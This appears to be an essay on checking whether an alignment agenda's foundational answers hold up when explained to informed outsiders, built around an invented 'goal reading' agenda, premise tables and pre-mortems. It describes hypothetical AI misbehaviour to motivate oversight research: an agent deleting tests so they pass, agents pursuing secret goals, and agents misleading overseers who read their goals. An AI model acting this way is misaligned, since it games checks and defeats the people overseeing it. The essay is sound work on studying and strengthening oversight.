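# Testing whether an alignment agenda's foundational answers can be explained to informed outsiders

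## What the test asks and what its results can mean

An alignment agenda is a research programme for making AI systems do what their designers or users intend, together with the reasons for expecting the programme to work. Dozens exist, and the research group Arb Research catalogues them every year. Its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers work as different as filtering the data that models learn from, decoding what happens inside a neural network, and proving theorems about ideal agents. Each agenda depends on a few basic claims about what could go wrong with AI and why this particular work would help. One way to examine these claims is to explain them to capable people who work elsewhere and see whether those people understand and agree with them.

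In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published his view of agent foundations, a research agenda at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's researchers sought a mathematical account of how an ideal agent reasons and decides. Dewey had asked them many times why they thought catastrophe was likely without this research, and he wrote that he often had trouble coming away with "crisply articulated reasons". He had the technical background to follow such reasons, and he thought well of the researchers.

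What does his trouble show about the agenda? Perhaps the reasons were bad. Perhaps they were good and nobody had yet put them into words, or they depended on concepts that take longer to acquire than a conversation lasts. It is also possible that there was more than one set of reasons. In its technical agenda MIRI had argued that foundational research possible today would make aligned systems easier to develop later, which leaves open how. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, wrote that the way this research helps "has been vague", and they reconstructed four cases for it from published and informal writing:

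- Incidental utility: the research yields some understanding that is useful for safety, and need not be the best use of anyone's time.
- Deconfusion: people are confused about basic notions such as agency, and have no hope of aligning advanced AI until they are less so.
- Precise specification: the research can produce a theory exact enough to build at least one advanced system whose workings its builders understand.
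- Prediction: the research can produce a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any advanced system will do, including systems built by methods that nobody understands.

The last two cases differ greatly, because one is a "there exists" claim and the other is a "for all" claim. Rice and Manheim found that proponents had sometimes used more than one of these cases or left it unclear which they meant. They also found that some critics seemed to be attacking the prediction case, although no MIRI researcher appeared to have made it. Someone in Dewey's position could have understood every conversation without getting one consistent answer.

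### The four foundational answers

An agenda's foundational answers explain what problem it addresses, why solving that problem would help, why its concepts fit real AI systems, and what would show that the agenda is wrong.

Goal reading is an agenda invented here as an example. Its researchers study language-model agents. They want to find the pattern of internal activity that encodes an agent's goal and translate it into a sentence a human overseer can read. The problem is that an agent's actions can look right while it pursues something other than what its user asked for. For example, an agent told to repair a program until it passes its tests may aim only to make the tests pass, and delete them because that is quicker. An overseer who could read the goal before the agent acted could stop it. The researchers think their concepts fit because a network that plans over many steps must keep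 some record of what the plan is for, and they expect that record to look much the same across tasks. They would consider the agenda wrong if they trained models to pursue a secret goal and their readings identified that goal no better than a guess from the models' behaviour.

Most of the risk in goal reading comes from the answer about concepts. "Goal" is a word we ordinarily use to describe people. A network might have no goals to read, only many separate tendencies that together produce behaviour that looks purposeful. Philosophers would call this a question of ontology, the set of basic concepts a field uses to describe its subject.

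Naming the problem an agenda addresses can commit it to a disputed view. The website of the *Shallow Review* sorts agendas by the problems they could address. It lists 24 under the difficulty of specifying human values and six under the difficulty of building a capable system that does not resist shutdown or modification. Its compilers describe each problem as a core challenge or assumption in "one particular view of the field". An outsider who does not share that view will have objections before the agenda's own argument begins.

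### Understanding and agreement

An informed outsider has the technical skill to follow the argument but does not work on the agenda and has no stake in it. Without that skill, a reader's failure to follow the argument shows only that the mathematics was hard. The outsider should have no stake because people seldom find fatal flaws in a programme that pays them, or merits in one that competes with theirs for funding.

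After the outsider has heard an answer and questioned its authors, the test can end in three ways. *Incomprehension* means the outsider cannot restate the answer in a form its authors accept. Someone who hears about goal reading and says "so you check the instructions the model received" has not understood it, even if they add that it sounds like a fine idea. *Reasoned rejection* means the outsider restates the answer correctly and gives a specific objection that stands after the authors reply. For goal reading, the objection might be that the pattern could be the model's record of what the user wants, which a disobedient model would also need, and that the researchers cannot tell this record apart from the goal that drives the model's actions. *Acceptance*, or a pass, means the outsider restates the answer correctly and finds it well supported. Sometimes an outsider restates the answer correctly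 but remains unpersuaded and cannot say why. This fits none of the three results, and the sensible course is to keep asking until they can state an objection or their doubt goes away.

Surveys that ask experts only whether they agree cannot distinguish these results. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, about their familiarity with ideas from AI safety as well as their opinions. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. About 63 percent had never heard of it or only heard of it, and 21 percent knew it fairly well or well. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. If the same people answered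 both questions, at least 14 percent of them agreed with something close to the conclusion but had at most heard of the concept.

The respondents least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. The data only weakly support this, because worry may lead people to read about safety rather than the other way round, and only about a tenth of the 1,090 people invited took part. Field also gave participants one of four short readings at random, one of them a magazine article that did not mention existential risk, and found no clear effect on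 their views. People learn little from five minutes with an excerpt, so familiarity may still matter, but this was the only part of the survey that could have shown that understanding changes people's views.

### The case for explaining to outsiders

Explaining something in full tends to expose gaps that the explainer had not noticed. The standard demonstration is a 2002 experiment by Rozenblit and Keil, described in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024). Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts,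 film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found the same illusion about the consequences of policy proposals. Explaining why a piece of alignment research would prevent a particular failure also means explaining a mechanism, so researchers may overestimate how well they understand that too.

Specialists can also overrate how well they explain their own subject. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Fisher and Keil found that educated people were generally accurate about how well they could explain things but overrated themselves on topics from their own field of study, apparently because they did not notice how much detail they had forgotten. Other work that Gaviria and Corredor cite suggests that people also overrate their knowledge of a topic when they think others in their community understand it well. This could be a serious problem in a small research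 group, where every member may suppose that a colleague has worked out why the concepts apply to real systems.

People can discover gaps in their understanding by writing an explanation down, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did, and this needs no outsider. But authors are poor judges of which steps a reader will miss. In the experiments behind *The curse of knowledge when predicting others' knowledge* (2023), learning a set of facts made people worse at estimating what novices knew, and getting them to rely less on their own knowledge did not help. They lacked information about other people, which an author can get by asking some. Outsiders can also ask questions. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, note that scientists who have to explain a model sometimes discover the limits of their understanding, especially when the listener presses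 for clarification.

A field has more to gain from this test when its members talk mostly to each other. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and the mistakes they named most often included insularity and overreliance on overly theoretical argument. He also observed that many of the field's ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversation. Outsiders will question assumptions that colleagues can let pass because they all share them.

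### The case against, and the two errors

A correct answer can fail the test because new concepts take time to learn and outsiders have little time. Shiffrin and colleagues remark that a mathematics professor lecturing on current results is not surprised when only one or two other professors attend, because nobody else could follow. Nobody treats the low attendance as evidence against the results, although in mathematics the one or two who can follow can also check the proofs. A correct result can also come with a bad explanation. In the 1690s Isaac Newton correctly worked out which of three dice outcomes was the most probable, but his verbal explanation would have given wrong answers for slight variants of the problem. An examiner who heard only that explanation would have had good grounds to reject a correct answer.

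A clear explanation can also mislead. Shiffrin and colleagues suggest that listeners sometimes find an account clearer and more satisfying when the person giving it only partly understands the subject. They also distinguish comprehending a message from understanding the thing it describes. Someone can restate an answer faultlessly and still know no more about AI than the people who wrote it, who may know very little.

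Two entries on the *Shallow Review* website show that an explanation can be clear without being candid about its assumptions. The entry on steering, a technique that changes a model's internal activity while it runs, justifies the work with assumptions including "assume no mesaoptimisers, assume that zero-shot deception is hard". (A mesaoptimiser is a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one its designers trained it for.) Most outsiders would be lost by the second line, but for a reader who knows the vocabulary, the entry comes close to listing the ways its case could be wrong. The entry on pragmatic interpretability is easy to follow. It says that by applying their tools to concrete problems, researchers can quickly develop ways of monitoring and controlling models that help with real safety issues, such as detecting hidden goals. But it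 gives little hint of what would have to be true for this to work on more capable systems. The compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, so neither is a fair sample of what the researchers themselves could say.

The test can give the wrong result in two ways. It can fail a sound agenda, meaning one whose foundational answers are true or well supported, whether or not they persuade anyone. This is more likely when the vocabulary is unfamiliar. Suppose that networks store their goals in readable form, but the goal-reading team can explain this only in terms from its own papers. The outsiders give up, and the agenda loses its funding. The test can also pass an unsound agenda, which is more likely when the vocabulary is familiar. Suppose that networks don't store goals in readable form, but "goal" is such a familiar word that each outsider assumes a meaning for it, restates the answer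 fluently and approves.

A stricter rule does not eliminate both errors. A funder who drops an agenda whenever one outsider in five fails to follow it will lose more sound agendas, while a funder who keeps any agenda that one outsider in five accepts will fund more unsound ones. How much a result should count depends on how often each error occurs. The test also takes time, and a handful of McLean's interviewees objected to his whole project because they thought people in AI safety already spend too long on theories of how their work will have an impact.

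### Why so much rests on argument in alignment

Engineers can often do without a complete explanation, and a muddled one does little harm if the design works. Shiffrin and colleagues describe a dispute over whether anyone fully understands why aircraft wings work, and point out that manufacturers test their designs in wind tunnels rather than relying on the equations alone.

Some alignment work can be tested directly. A team developing a method for reading a model's goals, for example, can train a model to pursue a secret goal and check whether the method identifies it. A skeptic can inspect the result even if the idea behind the method was poorly explained. But the team cares most about whether the method will work on later systems, more capable than any now available for testing. Those systems might store their goals differently, or act so that an overseer reads the wrong goal. Success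 on today's models is evidence about later systems only if the two are similar in the relevant respects, and the outsider has to judge the argument that they will be.

Many of the basic claims in alignment cannot currently be tested by experiment, though some become testable over time. Researchers could once only discuss whether a model might deceive its trainers, and now they run experiments on it. Experiments eventually produce results that supporters of a mistaken theory cannot explain away. Until they are possible, people have to decide which agendas to fund and join based largely on arguments, and the judgement of someone who has followed an argument and has no stake in it is among the few checks they have.

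## Writing the foundational answers so that an outsider can examine them

An outsider can only examine an argument that somebody has written down. McLean found many of the field's ideas in lunchtime conversation, where people respond to a puzzled look with a new explanation and nobody later compares it with the old one. The test therefore starts with a two- or three-page document that answers the four questions and that its authors are willing to stand by.

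### The Heilmeier questions

George Heilmeier, who ran the US military research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for people proposing speculative engineering projects. The agency still uses them for every programme it considers. According to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, proposers explain what they are trying to do, using "absolutely no jargon". They describe how it is done today and the limits of current practice, then explain what is new in their approach and why it should succeed. They also say who cares, what difference success would make, what the risks are, how much the project will cost, how long it will take, and what mid-term and final "exams" will check for success.

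Cost and time matter to a funder but have no bearing on whether an alignment agenda is sound. Most of the other questions carry over, with some changes:

- The problem: what goes wrong, in which systems, and what would someone watching see?
- The help: suppose the research succeeds completely. Who then does what differently, and which failure does that prevent?
- The fit: for each main concept, what would a researcher have to find inside a real system, or in its behaviour, to conclude that the concept applies to it?
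- The refutation: what result would make the authors give up the idea?

Heilmeier did not ask about fit. Someone who proposes to read a network's goals has to argue that networks have goals, whereas someone who proposes a better radar seldom has to argue that aircraft exist. Answering the question about refutation also takes more than setting an exam. A team that fails an exam can blame the schedule or a weak first attempt and keep its theory, so it needs to name a result that it could not explain that way.

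### From an answer to a list of premises

Good prose can hide a weak step in an argument, because the reader has to guess which sentences the conclusion depends on. Authors can prevent this by breaking each answer into numbered premises that together imply the conclusion. Joseph Carlsmith did this in his report on the risk from power-seeking AI and gave each premise a probability.

Each premise should be labelled "proved" if it has a mathematical proof, "measured" if someone has observed it in real systems, or "judged" if the authors believe it for reasons that fall short of both. Authors most often misapply "proved", because a theorem applies only to things that satisfy its assumptions. In *The Plan*, an overview of his agenda for understanding agency, John Wentworth expects his work on abstraction to yield strong tools for interpreting neural networks. He points to a simple theorem for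 the rough idea, and adds that "some nontrivial steps" remain before it applies to networks. The theorem would be labelled "proved" and those steps "judged", and an outsider should spend nearly all their time on the steps.

The authors then give each premise a probability, assuming the premises above it are true, and name an observation that would count against it. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientists can uncover gaps in their understanding with formal models and with preregistration, which means publishing predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data. Naming the observation in advance is a small version of preregistration. It also makes vague premises easy to spot, because the authors cannot think of an observation that would count against them.

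### Goal reading, before and after

The goal-reading team's first draft might run like this:

> Advanced agents may develop misaligned objectives that behavioural oversight cannot detect. Decoding an agent's goal representation lets us find these objectives before they cause harm, much as a scan reveals a disease before the patient has symptoms. Our approach should scale to future systems because capable planning requires goal representations.

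Everyone on the team would endorse this draft, but an outsider could not tell from it whether such agents exist yet, what a goal representation is, or what an overseer would do with one. The draft explains what the tool is for but not how it works. People often confuse the two, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024). Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work.

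The team's revision begins with the agent that deletes the tests and an overseer who reads the agent's aim in a plain sentence in time to stop it. The team now claims that goal reading will make this possible, for today's agents and for later ones, if five premises are true. The agenda and the probabilities are both invented.

| Premise | Basis | Probability, if those above are true | What would count against it |
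|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents sometimes pursue an aim the user did not ask for, and overseers who see only their actions notice too late | Measured | 0.95 | Such overseers catch nearly every case in time |
| 2. An agent that plans over many steps keeps an internal record of what the plan is for, and acts on it | Judged | 0.7 | Researchers alter the supposed record and the agent's plans stay the same |
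| 3. The record looks much the same across tasks | Measured, in small models only | 0.8 | A reader trained on some tasks does no better than guessing on others |
| 4. The team can turn the record into a sentence that lets an overseer tell an unwanted aim from the requested one | Judged | 0.5 | Overseers with accurate readings still approve agents that are about to cheat |
| 5. Premises 2 to 4 will also be true of more capable agents | Judged | 0.6 | Readings get less accurate with each more capable model |

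The first draft lacked the fourth premise, which the team found only when one of them tried to write the sentence that the overseer would read in the example. An agent about to delete the tests aims to make the tests pass. An agent about to repair the program honestly could have the same aim, since the user asked for a program that passes. The reading is "make the tests pass" in both cases, and the overseer approves both. A useful reading would also have to show what the agent counts as success, or which shortcuts it is prepared to take, and the team had never tried to extract either.

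The team's planned experiment with secret goals would have missed this too. A secret goal such as praising a particular brand of car is so different from the user's request that a correct reading reveals it immediately. Goal reading could pass that experiment perfectly and still be useless in the case that motivated it. A better experiment would use pairs of agents that differ only in whether they will take a forbidden shortcut, and ask overseers to use the readings to tell which agent is which.

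Multiplying the five probabilities gives about 0.16. Without the fourth premise, the product is 0.32, so by its own estimates the team had been twice as confident as it should have been.

### What writing does to the writer

Finding such a gap can be unsettling, and psychologists have measured something like that feeling. Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their understanding of devices such as zips and can openers lower after trying to explain them. Their initial overconfidence is called the illusion of explanatory depth. The ratings probably didn't fall because the scale was vague, since participants were first shown what a poor, a middling and a thorough explanation of a crossbow looked like, according to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. Gaviria and Corredor report an estimate from two of the original studies that puts the drop at about half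 a standard deviation. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

An agenda is more like a policy than a zip, because it proposes doing something now so that something else happens later. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, asked 198 Americans to rate how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and then to explain how two of them worked. After the explanations, average ratings of understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Opinions also became slightly more moderate. Among participants who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, the average distance from the neutral midpoint fell from 1.41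 to 1.28, out of a possible 3.

A second experiment compared people who explained how a policy worked with people who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Listing reasons lowered people's ratings of their own understanding less than explaining did, and it did not change their opinions. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that reasons can draw on values, hearsay and general principles, none of which require much knowledge. Alignment researchers can also argue for an agenda by saying that the problem is important, that few people work on it or that the mathematics is promising, without describing how the agenda would work. This is why the question about help is about who does what differently.

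The effect on opinions has not held up. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) closely replicated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 participants, and ran a third study, with 343, that followed up an experiment on donations to advocacy groups. Explaining again lowered people's ratings of their understanding, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. FORRT's replication atlas lists another failed replication, by Walker and colleagues in 2023. Writing out the answers may likewise make researchers less sure they understand the details of their agenda but leave them just as committed to it, so the outsiders are still needed.

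Lower confidence is also a poor guide to where a gap is. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who had tried to explain a zip also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Wilson points out that even participants who only copied out a text gave somewhat lower ratings the second time, so part of the drop may come from rating oneself twice. Explaining also seems to have an effect specific to the thing explained. In *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis with six preregistered experiments, ratings fell more when people's explanations were worse than their first ratings implied, but only for the things they had explained. If an author feels less sure after a day of writing but can't point to a missing step, the feeling may mean little.

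All these experiments tested members of the public on things they had probably never had to explain before, so the results may not apply to someone who has worked on goal reading for five years. The closest evidence, from *The Curse of Expertise*, concerns subjects that people had studied, but a working researcher has had less time to forget. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) hypothesizes several reasons why scientists may have the illusion too. One is that journals give detailed instructions for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. Another is that scientists have no correct expert answer to compare theirs with, whereas Rozenblit and Keil could show their participants how a zip really works. The second reason seems right for alignment, where nobody yet knows how goals will be stored in systems that haven't been built. No experiment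 described here tested whether writing out a research plan improves it.

### Proposing and breaking

A team can look for gaps more deliberately by assigning someone to break the proposal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on alignment, is unsatisfied with an algorithm if it can see "any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down". In its report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows), ARC presents this as a game. A builder proposes a training method, a breaker describes a situation in which it would fail, and the builder tries to fix it.

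For goal reading, the game might begin with the builder proposing to train a reader on agents whose goals the team knows because it instilled them. The breaker replies that the reader might learn to recognise traces of the training that instilled the goal. A goal that an agent acquired by accident would leave no such traces, so the reader would report no problem. The builder then adds agents that acquired unwanted goals by accident. The breaker objects that the team knows only about the accidental goals that showed in the agents' behaviour, while the reader is supposed to find those that don't show.

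At this point the builder must either find a new idea or add the premise that a reader trained on goals visible in behaviour will also work on goals that behaviour hides. The builder writes this premise into the document and labels it as judged, so that outsiders can challenge it.

ARC says the method lets researchers consider many ideas quickly and rule out most algorithms without implementing them. But they may miss strategies that exploit some important structure in realistic models. For example, networks might store every goal in the same way regardless of how they acquired it, in which case the breaker's first story is false and the builder conceded something unnecessarily. The rule suits a group searching for an algorithm that works even in the worst case. If a funder applied it to whole agendas, few or none would pass, because almost any agenda has a plausible story of failure. The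 stories are more useful to the written answers as a source of premises than as grounds for rejection.

### How a careful document still goes wrong

A long enough list of premises can make any agenda look hopeless. If ten premises each get 80 percent, the probability that all of them are true is only 11 percent, though no single estimate is harsh. Splitting a premise can also lower the result. The second premise in the table combines two claims, that the agent keeps a record and that it acts on it. If the team lists them separately and gives each 0.7, it cuts the probability of the pair from 0.7 to 0.49 without having learned anything. People also tend to forget to judge each premise on the supposition that the earlier ones are true, so they count the same doubt several times.

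The product also leaves out other ways of succeeding. If goal records differ from task to task, the third premise is false, but the team could still build a separate reader for each kind of task. If the last two premises are as probable as before, this route adds about 4 percentage points and brings the total to 20 percent. Wentworth gives his plan a better than even chance of working in time, partly because there are many variations on the two paths he describes and some entirely different paths. That is reasonable, but an outsider cannot check paths that nobody has described. Counting routes can also inflate the estimate, since five independent routes at 30 percent each give an 83 percent chance that at least one works. As a safeguard, the authors can estimate the probability of the conclusion directly before they multiply the probabilities of the premises. If the two figures are far apart,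 the authors have either misjudged a premise or left out a route.

Analogies cause trouble when they replace a step in an argument. Wentworth argues that researchers don't yet understand alignment well enough to tell whether a change has brought them closer to it, so iterating on today's measures won't get them there, just as extending the range of gliders would never get anyone to the Moon. The analogy makes his claim clear but gives no reason to think that alignment is like going to the Moon rather than crossing the Atlantic, which aeroplanes managed after years of gradual improvement. Because an opposite analogy is this easy to find, his argument has to rest on his list of basic questions about agents that nobody can yet answer.

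The goal-reading draft's comparison to a medical scan has a similar weakness, though a useful one. Doctors trust scans because surgeons and pathologists have checked many of them against the diseased tissue itself. Asking what goal readings could be checked against leads directly to the breaker's objection about goals that behaviour conceals.

People who use jargon have the hardest time noticing it. Suppose the team defines a goal representation as whatever a goal reader recovers, and a goal reader as a tool for recovering goal representations. Both definitions sound technical, but neither explains anything because each depends on the other. Readers may not object, either. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 people and found that jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, even when the researchers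 had made up the words. One circular explanation was that crushed sweets give off light because crushing them can produce visible light. Participants liked it better when colliding "charged leptons" were added. They seem to have assumed that the unfamiliar terms filled the gap. Adding jargon to complete explanations did not make them more satisfying, and it made them harder to follow.

The effect shrank when participants tried to write an explanation themselves. Informed outsiders know more than these participants did, but they may be just as willing to assume that a term from someone else's subfield means something. Authors can guard against this by tracing each term through its definitions to something an outsider could observe. For example, "goal representation" could stay in the document if it meant a pattern of activity that changes what the agent works towards when researchers alter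 it.

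## Running a pre-mortem on the agenda

Once a team has written out its premises, it can run a pre-mortem, in which it assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why. This way, nobody has to argue that the plan might fail. If the team only asked whether each premise is true, people who have worked on the idea for years would probably say yes.

### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein introduced the method to a wide audience in a short magazine article. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, blames many failed projects on people's reluctance to voice doubts while there is still time to change the plan. His procedure has five steps:

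1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason for the failure they can think of, especially reasons they would normally keep quiet about.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until the list is complete.
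5. After the session, the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners of air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, someone who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. People on the team had known about both the problem and the solution, but neither had come up in the kickoff meeting.

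A pre-mortem also lets people impress colleagues by explaining how the project will fail, which a newcomer would be unlikely to try in most kickoff meetings. McDermott (2023), who took part in one of Klein's pre-mortems as a new graduate, remembers feeling that she had to say something insightful to show she belonged in the room.

Contractors at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, took up the method soon after Klein's article. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report from an association of energy contractors, gives their rules. Nobody talks during the writing, which can last 20 minutes, so that the most vocal people don't steer everyone else. At the end, each person gets the same small number of sticky notes to put on the risks that worry them most. The report also recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection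 to the project.

### Adapting it to research

Unlike a construction project, an alignment agenda usually has no deadline, so its researchers can always say that it needs more time. The team therefore has to choose a date and decide what failure would look like by then. Most agendas are more likely to fade away than to end in a spectacular disaster, so fading away is the better failure to imagine. The goal-reading team might imagine that it is December 2029 and that no developer uses goal readings, no overseer has stopped an agent because of one, and no other research builds on the work.

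The team members write down causes alone and read them out, as in Klein's version. They then sort the causes by asking which foundational answer they would have written differently if they had known. A cause that leaves all four answers standing, such as the main funder closing down, goes in a separate group. Finally, they give each cause an early sign that they could notice well before 2029, and one person agrees to look for it on a set date. The goal-reading team's list might include these:

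| Cause of failure | Answer that failed | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Most harm came from agents that did exactly what a malicious user asked | Problem | Few incident reports from 2027 involve an aim the user did not ask for |
| Overseers received hundreds of readings a day and approved them without looking | Help | In the first trial with working engineers, most approvals take two seconds |
| Agents had many separate tendencies and no single record of a goal | Fit | The reader needs retuning for every new kind of task |
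| Predictions kept failing, and each time the team blamed the reader and built another | Refutation | After a second failed prediction, the team has not changed a single premise or probability |
| The main funder closed down | None | The funder postpones its yearly decision |

If the team blames short timelines ("Capable agents arrived before our method was ready"), that cause belongs under help, though it is easy to mistake for bad luck like losing a funder. If goal reading takes six years to develop, the team's claim that it would help already assumed that six years were available. The written answers need to include that premise.

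### What the experiments measured

People who recommend pre-mortems often cite a 30 percent improvement. Klein takes the figure from a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, and describes it as an increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons" for future outcomes when people imagine that an event has already happened. But according to Collins, in *The premortem*, participants in that study gave about 30 percent more reasons, and the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were, so the extra ones may have been bad.

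Other writers have repeated the figure and sometimes enlarged the claim. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) gives much the same version as Klein's. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of how a health centre could help smokers quit, presents it as a 30 percent gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. A count of reasons cannot show that pre-mortems make forecasts more accurate.

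*How to Catch a Black Swan* provides better evidence on quality, from an experiment in which Gallop compared pre-mortems with brainstorming. Collins describes the version Gallop and colleagues published in 2016. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real case, so the researchers knew which serious risks the original planners had missed. An expert panel scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both, proposed better changes to the plan, and were better at naming the risks the original planners had missed.

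This is encouraging, although 101 people make only about 20 teams. The panel could also draw on long experience with weapons and on a case whose outcome was known. No panel could yet score the goal-reading team's causes that way. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, describes a similar result from 2009. Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa asked 111 auditors from a large accounting firm to look for possible fraud, and those who did a pre-mortem identified more risks, and better ones, than those who brainstormed.

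EFCOG's report covers 39 pre-mortems for projects at Savannah River, which took about three hours each and identified 32 risks on average. Of the 425 risks that ended up in the projects' official registers, 74 percent came from the pre-mortems and the rest from later structured reviews. That share makes the method look more effective than the data can show, because the pre-mortem came first and so was credited with every obvious risk, and EFCOG did not check which risks came true.

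Several other experiments measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some did a pre-mortem; others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique or were in a control group. By Collins's account, the pre-mortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott also found a drop in confidence among 53 students who considered a plan for dealing with a security breach at their university. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between groups and individuals. A researcher working alone may therefore benefit too, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference.

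Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and none of these students found out whether the plan would have worked. In the flu experiment, confidence also rose most in the pre-mortem group once participants had written down solutions. The goal-reading team could also write "test the reader on more tasks" next to a cause and feel more confident without having tested anything.

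Assuming that failure has already happened may matter. Sanna and Schwarz had reported that students became less overconfident about an exam after listing reasons they might do poorly. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) failed to replicate this. Those students considered failure only as a possibility, whereas Veinott and her colleagues credited part of their result to treating it as certain. But these studies didn't compare the two exercises directly, and the failed replication could have other explanations.

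A pre-mortem can also produce a good list of reasons for failure but lead to few changes in the plan. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied ten teams, with a total of 68 members, on year-long projects to develop games. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One of the main reasons was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branches, yet few teams revised their plans to make the games simpler. This limit matters for an agenda whose central concept is wrong, because tweaks won't save it. In a remark quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman guessed that a pre-mortem generally won't cause people to abandon a plan they are about to adopt, but that they will probably tweak it in useful ways.

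Some of the benefit of a pre-mortem may come simply from talking before starting work. *Tackling upcoming projects* (Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues, 2023) tested an "event preview", in which a team discusses the result it wants, what could help or hinder it, and what to do. In the study, 119 teams of three solved puzzles, some after a preview and some without one, and the previews showed promising results for performance and communication. The teams without a preview did no comparable exercise, so the study doesn't show whether a pre-mortem would have done better or worse than the preview.

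### When a team blames the world

Even a team that takes the exercise seriously may write the wrong kind of list. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or solved anagrams. Some imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome that was not described as good or bad, or did no such exercise.

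People who imagined failure became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success. They also blamed more of the outcome on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. When participants then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction, the groups did not differ in how much they did.

People who imagined failing at a task attributed more of the result to outside causes than people who imagined succeeding at it. Luck does decide many basketball games, so blaming it can be accurate, but it affects wins as well as losses. The results may not carry over fully to research, because the participants were thinking alone about their own performance. A colleague can object when someone blames everything on the funder, though colleagues who share a concept may be equally reluctant to blame that concept.

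For goal reading, the pre-mortem could produce a page of plausible causes of failure, such as "capable AI came too soon", "developers wouldn't let us study their best models" and "nobody good applied for our jobs". The list would look frank, but nobody reading it would suspect that agents might have no goals to read.

The team can check for this with the probabilities in its table of premises, which multiply to 0.16. The team therefore thinks there is an 84 percent chance that at least one premise is false. The chance that the first premise is true and the second false is 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.29. The chance that the first three are true and the fourth false is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.27. Each is roughly a third of the 84 percent.

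So if the agenda's argument fails, there is about a one in three chance that the first thing wrong with it is that agents keep no goal record that they act on, and about the same chance that the records exist but the readings don't let overseers tell good aims from bad. Suppose the team members now put their sticky notes on the causes they think most likely. Some notes should go on other causes, because the table leaves out funding and staff. But if almost none go on these two, either the table or the notes don't match what the members believe.

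The simplest remedy is to require at least one cause for each foundational answer. The Savannah River data give this some support. The later reviews, which found the remaining 26 percent of risks, went through each project part by part and used topic lists as prompts. EFCOG suggests that this may be why they found risks the pre-mortem had missed, although by then the teams also knew more about their projects.

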